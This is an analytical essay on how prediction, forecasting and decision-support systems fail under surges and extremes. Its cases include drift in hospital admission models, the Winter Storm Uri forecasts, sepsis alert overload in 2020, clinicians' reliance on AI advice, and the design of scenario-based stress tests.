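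Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency attendances from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.035 to 7.42, about 12% of the roughly 62 patients admitted each day. The worst quarter was early 2022, when the state had its first major wave of COVID-19.

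The starting figure of 0.035 is too low to be a fair baseline. Daily admissions vary by several beds through chance alone, so an average error that small must be a net figure, in which days with too many predicted beds cancel out days with too few. The figure also comes from the period used to build the model. The lowest quarterly error in the later data, 0.47 beds, is a fairer comparison and still far below 7.42. The pandemic was not the only cause of the errors, because patients' recorded complaints already differed markedly from the training data in the years before it.

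Some common measures would not have revealed the problem in Perth. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) improved from 0.129 to 0.119, presumably because better ranking outweighed worse calibration. In Southampton, average precision rose during the pandemic while the AUC fell, simply because the hospital was admitting a larger share of patients. When Duckworth and colleagues held recall at 75%, the model raised more false alarms than before the pandemic.

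The way an outcome is defined may help explain which models stay calibrated. Kidney injury is defined by blood creatinine and urine output, which mean much the same in a crowded hospital as in a quiet one, whereas admissions and diagnosis codes depend on staff decisions. At the German community hospital, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, which the researchers identified from discharge codes, but not for kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that changes in coding could explain this. They ruled out two other explanations, since the kidney model stayed calibrated when they reduced the amount of data and when they made the condition artificially rare, but they didn't test the coding explanation.

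### Retraining during and after a surge

Retraining helped in Perth, where Williams and colleagues simulated retraining the model every three or six months on all the data available by then. The AUC rose to about 0.89 in both cases, and the average bed error fell to 4.5 beds with quarterly retraining and 4.0 with half-yearly. The difference between the two schedules was small enough to be chance. The error still grew over the six years. Each new quarter was only a small part of an expanding training set, so the model still relied mostly on older patterns.

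In Munich, retraining seemed to make models worse. Andonov and colleagues added data from the first wave to their training set and tested the new models on patients from the following four months. Their boosted-tree model had an AUC of 0.907 with the first-wave data and 0.931 without them, and a neural network had 0.747 with them and 0.907 without. They conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because a model may learn from temporary changes.

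That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Patients from the first wave made up only 2% of the new training set. The retrained models also did worse on their own held-out patients, almost all of whom came from before the pandemic. The tree model's AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.923, and the neural network's fell from 0.942 to 0.877. The team chose new settings for each model from about 12,000 possible inputs, so the retraining process itself may have produced worse models, regardless of the first-wave data.

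The amount of data limits what a hospital can correct during a surge. The hospital in Perth received about 1,450 emergency patients a week. From one week's data, it could estimate a new admission rate of 30% to within about 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to adjust the model's average prediction. In Munich, the 22 deaths among 2,251 patients over two months give a death rate of 1.0%, plus or minus 0.4 points. Adjusting the average takes far less data than relearning the effects of hundreds of inputs, so a hospital can often recalibrate a model when it has too little data to retrain it.

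A retrained model also needs comparison with a simple rule. Before the pandemic, King and colleagues' forecasts for the London hospital were off by 4.0 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for a six-week rolling average. Models built on pandemic data had an average error of 4.2, compared with 4.9 for the rolling average, so their advantage had shrunk from 2.5 admissions to 0.7. As a percentage of actual admissions, the models' error rose from 17% to 30%.

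### Electricity demand in the lockdowns

A forecast can also fail because demand drops. When governments closed offices and factories in 2020, electricity use no longer depended on weather and day of the week in the usual way. Zhao and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their normal size.

Suppose a country normally uses 50 GW on a mild Tuesday, and its forecasts are usually off by 2%, or 1 GW. If a lockdown reduces demand by 15%, a model that uses only the temperature and the day of the week will forecast 7.5 GW too much. None of its inputs is unusual, so an out-of-distribution detector wouldn't flag the day. But the grid operator measures demand continuously, so it would see the change in the forecast errors within hours.

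A model that also uses the previous week's demand would adapt after about a week, but it would make the opposite error when the offices reopened. An operator could reduce both errors by giving the model the dates when restrictions start and end, though the model would have no past lockdown from which to learn the size of the effect.

### Winter Storm Uri in February 2021

During the lockdowns, demand was unusual even though the inputs were familiar. During Winter Storm Uri, the weather itself was extreme, and the power supply failed at the same time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, jointly investigated the blackout and reported their findings in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

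On the evening of 14 February, electricity demand on the grid run by ERCOT, the main operator in Texas, reached a winter record of 69.9 GW. Many power stations then began to fail. At 1:20 the next morning, ERCOT ordered the first power cuts. The grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, kept dropping. The operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17 GW of power stations from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They succeeded, but the cuts grew to 20 GW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 people died during the storm, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

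The demand forecasts were much more accurate than this outcome suggests. The table shows the errors in forecasts of peak demand on 15 February for ERCOT and the southern region of MISO, a neighbouring grid operator that also had to cut off customers.

| Forecast made | ERCOT | MISO South |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | 9.0% too low | 17.9% too low |
| 4 days ahead | 4.6% too low | 15.2% too low |
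| 3 days ahead | 4.1% too low | 12.5% too low |
| 2 days ahead | 0.4% too low | 5.7% too low |
| 1 day ahead | 0.05% too low | 1.2% too low |

ERCOT's day-ahead demand forecast was off by about 0.04 GW, and its five-day forecast was 6.9 GW too low. For more than two days from the morning of 15 February, an average of 34 GW of generation was unavailable, about five times the five-day forecast's error. The storm is a good example of several failures happening at once, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but it is poor evidence that demand models break down in extreme cold.

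Staff may have contributed to the accuracy. In the week before the peak, ERCOT stopped relying on a single model for each day and combined several. At SPP, another neighbouring operator, a team that assesses uncertainty warned that the demand forecasts might be too low. An evaluation of the software alone would leave out both steps.

The earlier forecast errors still mattered for some decisions. Because of a public holiday, natural gas traders usually had to arrange their Saturday-to-Tuesday supplies on Friday 12 February, three days before the peak. That Friday, the forecasts for MISO South and ERCOT were still too low, by 3.9 GW and 3.2 GW respectively. An accurate forecast on Sunday came too late for a power station that should have bought more gas on Friday. A test therefore needs to measure the forecast error when someone has to act on it.

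Forecasts of supply were much worse. According to FERC and NERC, power station owners overestimated what their plants could deliver in the cold. Of the outages caused by freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum the owners said their plants were designed for. Freezing accounted for 44% of all outages and reductions in output, and fuel problems for 31%. In Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, gas production fell by more than half as wells and equipment froze or lost power. The power cuts meant to protect the grid also hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced the stations' fuel supply.

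Routine outage rates are a poor guide to the risk of such joint failures. Suppose a grid has 100 equal power stations, each out of service 9% of the time, independently of the others. On average 9 will be out, with a standard deviation of about 3, so losing 30 at once is practically impossible. But severe cold affects all the stations and their fuel supply together, and losing 30 becomes realistic. Even if the 9% is exactly right, assuming independence makes the estimate wrong. FERC and NERC recommend that each owner estimate the share of its capacity that operators can rely on in the forecast cold, taking into account whether a supplier can interrupt its gas.

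Zhao and colleagues mention sensor failures, but the blackout itself also left a gap in the records, because meters record the electricity customers use, not what they would have used if they had power. The peak demand of 76.8 GW for 15 February is therefore an estimate, about 7 GW above the highest load the grid had ever served in winter. A new model trained on that week's metered load without a correction would predict that demand falls in extreme cold. Its forecast for the next storm would be too low, but its error would look small when measured against the uncorrected records.

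### Late, missing and stale data

Hospital records have a similar problem, because a missing value often carries information. King and colleagues note that a patient in the resuscitation area may have frequent measurements while a patient in the waiting room has none, and this difference helps to predict admission. Hourani and colleagues left missing values unfilled so that their model could use such patterns, for instance when doctors order a test only if they are worried. During a surge, a missing value may instead mean that the laboratory is slow.

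Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are severely ill. Normally, a blood result is available within an hour for 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Then the laboratory falls behind and returns only half of these results within the hour.

| Per 1,000 patients | Normal day | Slow laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result after one hour | 740 | 870 |
| Severely ill patients among them | 20 | 60 |
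| Risk of severe illness without a result | 2.7% | 6.9% |

A model trained on normal days would still assign a 2.7% risk to patients without a result, when their true risk is 6.9%. This group would include three times as many severely ill patients. To avoid the error, the software has to distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one whose result hasn't come back yet.

Slow results can also make patients look as if they arrived more recently than they did. King and colleagues built twelve models for patients who had been in the department for different lengths of time, and laboratory results became important from about an hour after arrival. If results take twice as long as usual, a patient who has waited 90 minutes may have the kind of record that patients usually have after 45.

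Requests to a computer also form queues. Suppose a hospital's data server can process 100 requests a second and receives 98. If arrivals and processing times vary as they did in the clinic, the mean response time is 1/(100 − 98) = 0.5 seconds, and about 14% of requests take longer than one second. Many programs resend a request if they get no response within a set time, called a timeout. If they resend every request that takes longer than a second, the server receives about 111 requests a second, more than it can handle. The backlog then grows until the retries stop, even though the original load was within capacity. Engineers usually prevent this by limiting the number of retries and increasing the wait before each one.

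After a timeout, a program may leave a field blank or show the last value it received. The old value is more dangerous because it looks valid. In Hourani and colleagues' kidney-injury score, changes in blood pressure affect the estimated risk most, and a stable pressure lowers it. If a monitor's feed froze and the record repeated the last reading, a patient whose blood pressure was falling would appear stable, and the score would go down instead of up.

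Each input value needs a recorded measurement time and a maximum age, after which the software treats it as missing. The limit depends on how quickly the quantity changes. An hour may be too long for an intensive care patient's blood pressure, while a height measurement can stay valid for years. A tester can check these rules by delaying one data feed at a time during a simulated surge and comparing the output with the result from complete data.

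### Optimisers that can't keep up

Some decision-support systems search for the best plan instead of predicting an outcome. An airline's optimiser, for example, assigns crews to flights. There are 3.6 million ways to pair 10 crews with 10 flights, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 with 20. Good software rules out most of these without examining them, but limits on working hours, rest and location make the real problem harder. A disruption adds to the difficulty because more crews are in the wrong place and the software has to replan more often. If a calculation takes 40 minutes and new cancellations arrive every 20, each plan is out of date before it is finished.

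Southwest Airlines ran into this problem when a severe winter storm hit the United States shortly before Christmas 2022. Other airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest kept cancelling flights because it could no longer match its crews with its aircraft. It cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation, which imposed a $140 million penalty a year later for the airline's treatment of its customers.

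The crew-scheduling program was conventional optimisation software, not a model that had learned from data. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, testified about the breakdown before a US Senate committee in February 2023. By the company's account, last-minute cancellations came faster than its scheduling tools could process them. The optimiser could repair future flights but not a backlog of crew assignments that had already broken down. Staff had to rebuild the schedule by hand, and new disruptions repeatedly undid their work. The airline eventually flew about a third of its normal schedule for several days to move crews and aircraft back into position.

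A better forecast of the storm would not have removed this limit. To find it in advance, a tester would have to start the optimiser from a schedule that had already collapsed, keep cancelling flights while it ran, and check whether it could produce a usable plan before the next change.

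## Alerts and staff under surge load

Staff can fall behind during a surge, just as an optimiser can. Every alert creates a task for a nurse or doctor. The alert threshold is usually fixed, so the number of tasks depends on how many patients there are and how ill they are, not on how many staff are on duty.

### How a threshold creates work

The number of alerts per day is

alerts = patients × share flagged

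Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and its model flags 5% of them each day. That gives 20 alerts for a team that can review 30. During an epidemic the hospital has 500 patients, who are sicker on average, and the model flags 15% of them. The team now gets 75 alerts and leaves 45 unreviewed, even if every alert is correct.

Most of this increase comes from severity. If the model still flagged 5% of patients, 500 patients would produce only 25 alerts, which the team could handle. The change in severity doesn't have to be large. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold initially flags the top 5%, raising the average score by 0.6 standard deviations puts 15% of patients above the threshold.

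Recall counts a flagged case as a success whether or not anyone responds, so it doesn't reflect staff being unable to review every alert. Suppose the model flags 60% of true cases and staff get to 30 of the 75 alerts in no particular order. They then review only 24% of true cases. If a third of the team is also off sick, the figure drops to 16%.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in early 2020

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how the COVID-19 pandemic changed the number of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They collected scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 and aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

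The table gives daily figures for all the hospitals together.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
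| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients flagged generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. Their absence raises the share of patients flagged, but it can't raise the number of alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to 14%, with the same 953 alerts a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, model errors, or both.

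The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many alerts. The share of patients flagged there was rising at the time, which matches the nurses' reports.

Wong and colleagues treat dataset shift as only one possible explanation for the extra alerts, though Finlayson and colleagues blamed it for the false alarms at Michigan. More than a quarter of the patients who entered hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for people in real danger. Even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show how much each explanation contributed.

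The two explanations call for different responses. If most of the extra alerts are false, a hospital loses little by pausing them until it has recalibrated the model. If most are correct, a pause removes warnings about patients who need help, and the hospital should find more reviewers or a way to choose which alerts to review. Wong and colleagues point out that an accurate alert can still lead to the wrong treatment, because hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

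Reviewing a random sample of alerts can distinguish between these cases, which the number of alerts alone cannot do. If precision is normally 13%, a review of 100 alerts estimates it to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a doubling but not a slight drop.

### Four ways to reduce the load

Too many alerts can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff discount alerts or respond to them late after seeing many that were false or repeated. A hospital can limit the alert load in several ways, each of which can cause staff to miss a different kind of case. The table applies these methods to the 75 alerts in the example.

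| Remedy | Effect on the alerts | Patients it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Fewer alerts, though the number still varies with the surge | Those with moderately high scores, even when staff have time for them |
| Rank by urgency | All 75 alerts remain, with the highest risk first | Those near the bottom, who may get worse while they wait |
| Set a daily budget of 30 | No more than 30 alerts | Those below the top 30, who would have had an alert on a quieter day |
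| Suppress repeats | One alert per patient within a set period | Those who get worse during that period, or whose first alert nobody handled |

In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) report figures on the first remedy, using data from a hospital in Wigan, England. Hospitals in England use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which gives points for abnormal vital signs. A score of 7 or more calls for an emergency response. The team compared NEWS2 with a new model on 2,625 patients, 86 of whom later died in hospital or needed intensive care. The new model also uses laboratory results and recent trends, and it has an amber threshold and a higher red one.

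The last column below is a rough estimate calculated from the other two.

| Alert rule | Recall | Precision | Alerts per 100 deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% | 238 |
| NEWS2 of 8 or more | 27% | 19% | 142 |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18% | 23% | 78 |
| New model, amber | 20% | 45% | 44 |
| New model, red | 14% | 60% | 23 |

Raising the NEWS2 threshold from 7 to 9 removes two thirds of the alerts and more than half of the correct warnings. A new model improves this trade-off. Its amber alert catches slightly more deteriorations than a NEWS2 threshold of 9, with little more than half as many alerts. But its red alert still misses 86% of deteriorations, so Joshi and colleagues recommend using the model in addition to NEWS2.

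They also describe the model's performance as consistent when they extended the test to September 2025. It still did well compared with NEWS2, but the precision of the red alert over the whole period was only 39%. A hospital that had planned its staffing around 60% precision would have had more than twice as many false alarms per correct alert as it expected.

A daily budget avoids this uncertainty about workload because the threshold moves with the number of high scores, but it needs a rule for spreading the alerts over the day. If 75 patients cross the old threshold at an even rate and the system shows each alert as it comes, a budget of 30 will run out before 10 a.m. Ten alerts per eight-hour shift would be safer. The budget should also be a maximum rather than a quota, or staff will spend quiet days reviewing patients at low risk.

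Ranking keeps every alert but changes the order. If 15 of the 75 flagged patients are about to deteriorate, a team that reviews 30 alerts in order of arrival will reach 6 of those 15 on average, while a team using a perfect ranking would reach all 15. As in the earlier example of scarce beds, a ranking can stay useful after calibration has failed. A patient who always ranks just below the cut-off may never get a review, so a patient's rank should rise the longer they wait.

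Suppressing repeat alerts is the easiest remedy when many alerts concern the same patients. Joshi and colleagues note that a patient with a chronically fast breathing rate can trigger NEWS2 repeatedly without getting worse. Among alerts that came before a deterioration, 29% of those from NEWS2 were more than 84 hours early, compared with 7% of the red alerts. To limit the risk of missing a real deterioration, the system could silence repeats only after someone has responded to the first alert, and resume them early if the score rises further.

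### Ranking patients when ambulances are scarce

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Sweden that tested risk ranking of patients during real ambulance shortages. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of them, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient a machine-learning model rated as highest risk. In the others, the system calculated the risks but didn't show them.

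The team counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2, a score based on vital signs mostly measured by the ambulance crew on arrival. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of situations with the ranking and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been right 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct.

The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions were more likely with the ranking, but this is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations, and they report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result statistically insignificant. The trial also left out the most urgent patients, for whom a wrong ranking would do the most harm.

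### Wrong advice and ignored advice

The benefit of an alert or ranking also depends on whether staff follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 28 pathology staff, nearly all doctors. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

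The researchers measured how far each answer moved from the person's first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the final answer was 30%, the weight on the advice would be 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
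| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements replaced by wrong ones that matched the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error in both conditions. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes of mind more common, although the resulting errors were larger. That difference is based on 19 cases in each condition and could be due to chance.

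The rate of 19 in 280, about 7%, understates the danger of wrong advice, because the 280 include many cases in which the AI was right or the person was wrong from the start. But people's estimates vary between occasions, so some of the changes might have happened without any advice. Rosbach and colleagues add that time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown.

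The effect can be much larger when the advice is clearly wrong and staff have learned to trust it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't test time pressure.

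Staff also often ignore correct advice. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who could see the ranking sent the ambulance to the model's first choice 81% of the time. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always doing so would have raised the share of correct decisions from 68.3% to 72.2%. The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model's choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both.

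An earlier Danish trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, alerted dispatchers when a model identified a suspected cardiac arrest during an emergency call. It found no benefit, and Spangler and colleagues report that the Danish team blamed this on dispatchers not acting on the alerts.

Advice can also come too late. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians from six US health systems to treat 12 simulated injured children under a time limit. The clinicians decided whether to give each child a blood transfusion and whether to call for brain surgery. In some cases they saw a display that summarised the patient's data, in others they saw the same display plus a recommendation at the end, and in the rest they had no AI support.

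Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the system's summary and recommendation than without support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). But the system had a correct recommendation for 306 decisions, and clinicians made 103 of those decisions and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In another 69, they saw the correct recommendation and still gave a wrong answer, usually because they kept an answer they had already chosen.

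The recommendations may have contributed little to the improvement. After a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians switched to the right answer in 15 cases and to a wrong answer in another 15. Before any recommendation was visible, clinicians chose the correct answer in 64% of the cases that would later show one, compared with 55% of the cases with only the summary. The two displays were identical up to that point, so the difference may be chance, or clinicians may have paid more attention when they expected a recommendation.

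Earlier experiments seem to disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on AI. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two that may explain why, although neither used experts. When the AI's prediction came first, people with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong one. When people had to decide before they saw the advice, those with less time were less likely to change their minds and accept it. In both cases, hurried people tended to keep the first answer they had. A hospital can therefore expect time pressure to increase over-reliance on a score that is visible from the start, and neglect of an alert that arrives after a nurse has assessed the patient.

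More time alone may not solve the problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer decisions were associated with higher odds of rejecting wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09) but lower odds of accepting correct advice (0.58). Participants chose how long to take, and they may have spent longer on harder cases, which could explain part of both results. In the higher-stakes group, the link between time and rejecting wrong advice almost disappeared.

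### Testing staff and system together

These results mean that a hospital can't use a system's accuracy alone to predict how its staff will perform with it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes measuring the joint reliability of person and AI. In one of its examples, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 60%, so both miss 8% of them (0.2 × 0.4).

That calculation assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are independent, which is unlikely once people rely on the AI. If the person becomes less watchful and misses half of the hazards that the AI doesn't flag, together they miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of hazards, the same as the person alone. If the person misses more than half of them, adding the AI increases the number of missed hazards.

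Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a test of how well 450 nursing students and 12 nurses worked with AI predictions. Accurate predictions made participants 50% to 60% better at judging which patients would need urgent care. The most inaccurate predictions made them more than 100% worse on the study's measure, even when the screen also showed data that contradicted the prediction. The researchers recommend that every test of people working with AI include good, mediocre and poor AI output. Participants assessed only 10 patients in sequence, so a hospital would need to add the workload of a surge to its own test.

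The most useful measure for such a test is the share of patients who get the right action in time:

timely action rate = patients who needed an action and got the right one before the deadline / patients who needed an action

This rate includes patients whom staff find without an alert. It drops if the model misses a case, if nobody opens the alert, or if a nurse opens it and makes the wrong decision. Testers also need to count unnecessary actions, since a team could otherwise score well by treating everyone.

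A hospital could measure the rate in a simulation exercise that replays the records of past patients. Before the exercise, doctors who don't take part decide which patients needed action, what action they needed and by when. They should judge this by what later happened to each patient, not by the model's score, much as the Swedish trial judged the dispatchers by vital signs measured afterwards. Teams of the usual size then work through two-hour sessions with 20 patients at normal load and 60 in a surge, with and without alerts. They also answer phone calls and admit new patients, because staff have to handle alerts alongside other work.

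Alerts appear when the real system would have produced them, including any delay from late laboratory results. The testers add some wrong scores and leave out some correct alerts. Each team sees different patients in each session, and the order of the sessions varies between teams so that practice doesn't favour one condition. Invented results for ten teams show what such an exercise could reveal:

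| | Normal, no alerts | Normal, alerts | Surge, no alerts | Surge, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed an action | 40 | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Flagged by the system | – | 24 | – | 72 |
| Right action in time | 26 (65%) | 32 (80%) | 60 (50%) | 48 (40%) |

The model's recall is 60% at both loads, so a test of the model alone would show no difference. The alerts help at normal load, but in the surge teams do worse with them than without, perhaps because false alarms take up time that staff would have spent on the sickest patients.

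Ten teams would not be enough to prove this. To detect a drop from 50% to 40% reliably, the hospital would need, in each condition, nearly 400 patients who needed an action, and more if some teams are much better than others. A smaller exercise can still expose practical faults, such as alerts that nobody opens. With enough sessions, the hospital could repeat the surge with a ranked list or an alert budget. It could also run the surge at 30, 40 and 50 patients to find the load at which the original alerts stop helping. That load could become one of the system's declared operating limits.

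## Stress tests built from scenarios and simulated surges

A stress test needs extreme inputs, such as a surge of patients at a hospital, and the correct answers for them. Past disasters provide both, but there are few of them, so testers also alter real records or simulate events that have never happened.

### Replay of past extremes

In a replay, testers give a system the data that people had before and during a past event, in the order it arrived, and compare the system's output with what happened. A replay of Winter Storm Uri for a gas buyer would stop on Friday 12 February 2021, when buyers had to arrange four days of supplies. It would use that Friday's weather forecast, not the temperatures stations recorded later. The system must not have learned from the event either, so testers can't use this replay on a model whose training data include February 2021.

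*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) is a public set of extreme weather cases for testing weather models. It covers heatwaves, large freezes, days of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) from 2020 to 2024. Where possible, it compares forecasts with direct observations instead of the ERA5 reanalysis, which has known biases. It also measures errors that matter to people, such as the error in the daily minimum temperature during heatwaves, because hot nights give people no chance to cool down and can lead to more deaths.

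The benchmark includes "marginal" events for heatwaves, freezes and thunderstorm days so that models can lose points for false alarms. If it contained only disasters, a model that forecast a disaster every day would score well.

McGovern and colleagues drew some cases from news reports, research papers and suggestions from colleagues abroad, because no comprehensive free archive of extreme weather exists outside the United States. Events that few people reported are therefore less likely to be in the set. The team chose cases from 2020–2024 because developers often leave those years out of training, but some recent models train on the whole ERA5 archive. The team wants developers to exclude all five years, although forecasting services would like their models to learn from the most recent weather. The period also contains too few large freezes for a robust comparison.

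### Splits that reserve the most severe events

Testers can also hold out whole past events instead of random measurements. One flood produces many similar measurements, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) tests a model that predicts flood depths, and compares a random split with one that holds out 11 whole floods. The model's four error measures were 38% to 88% higher on the held-out floods than with the random split.

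Even this split did not test extremes, because any flood that supplied more than 5% of the samples, such as the one from Hurricane Harvey in 2017, stayed in the training data. A severity-based split reserves the most extreme events for testing, as the FourCastNet experiment did for strong cyclones. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, a random split can't replace it because both halves can contain equally extreme storms.

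*Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) contains an early example, called "leave-extreme-out" validation. The researchers compared two models that predict which land a flood will cover, in 126 areas of India and Bangladesh. When they held out one year at a time, the simpler model scored better in 70% of the areas. When they held out floods with higher water than any in the training data, that share fell to 57%, so the ordinary test had overstated the simpler model's advantage for extreme floods.

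Researchers have run few tests of this kind. *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes* (2022) could find only six studies showing that machine learning had reasonable skill on events with a return period of more than a few years. (The return period is the average time between events of at least a given size.)

Severity-based splits also remove the most important cases for training the model. After the test, a developer will usually retrain the model on all the data, which leaves no extreme cases for testing the final version. The test therefore evaluates the training method more than the system people will use.

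Both approaches soon run out of cases. *Hapi* (2026) evaluates a flood-forecasting model in the United States and reports results for floods at the 200-year and 500-year levels. At least half of the map cells had no more than two such floods in the whole test period. The study scores forecasts by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For forecasts one day ahead, the rule that current conditions will continue had the best F1 scores, 0.46 and 0.43. The paper attributes this to the very small number of events and doesn't test the rankings for statistical significance. It is also uncertain which floods belong in the test, because the flood levels come from a curve fitted to 44 years of annual maximum flows, a record far too short to establish the size of a 500-year flood.

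A tester can get more cases by altering a real event. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that would turn the storm west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered Fiona followed a track like Sandy's, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. They got similar results with four other hurricanes. But the weather model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and they don't know how much that affects the storms.

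### Scenario-based tests

Zhao and colleagues argue that constructed events should be the normal way to test forecasting systems. Their position paper defines and defends this method but doesn't include a finished benchmark or report tests of any model.

An ordinary test case is a pair, the past inputs *X* and the later outcome *Y*. In the proposal, a test case has five parts:

- the stressed input, *X̃*, which the model receives
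- the stressed target, *Ỹ*, which is the right answer under the abnormal conditions
- the scenario parameters, *Θ*, such as the length of a heatwave
- the failure operator, *φ*, which is the rule that turns ordinary records into stressed ones
- the difficulty score, *δ*, which the tester calculates from the parameters

The result is no longer a single average. It is a function of the parameters:

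error(*Θ*) = average of ℓ(*f*(*X̃*), *Ỹ*) over the test cases with parameters *Θ*

The parameters must meet four requirements. An expert in the field must be able to recognise them, which rules out quantities such as the step size of an adversarial attack. Testers must be able to combine them. They must describe a mechanism, such as what triggers a fault and how it spreads, and not only how often the fault occurs. Difficulty must rise predictably as the parameters become more severe.

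Zhao and colleagues also sort failures by how long they last and how many variables they involve. The electricity examples in the table are illustrations.

| | One variable | Several variables |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary event | Demand jumps on one hot afternoon | Temperature and demand each look normal but stop moving together |
| Lasting change | A lockdown lowers demand for months | Power cuts stop gas production, which shuts down more power stations |

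### A heatwave with failed temperature sensors

The earlier electricity example can be turned into such a test. The base record is a day of 34 °C with a load of 59.6 GW. The first parameter, *h*, is the number of degrees that a heatwave adds. The second, *s*, is the share of weather stations whose readings freeze at 34 °C. The forecasting model receives the average reading:

average reading = 34 + (1 − *s*) × *h*

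The model's forecast is correct up to 35 °C and rises by 3 GW per degree above that. The target, taken from the true load curve, is 72.4 GW at 38 °C and 88.4 GW at 42 °C. The table shows how far each forecast falls short.

| True temperature | All stations working | 25% frozen | 50% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 °C | 0 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| 38 °C | 0.9 GW | 3.9 GW | 6.9 GW |
| 42 °C | 4.9 GW | 10.9 GW | 16.9 GW |

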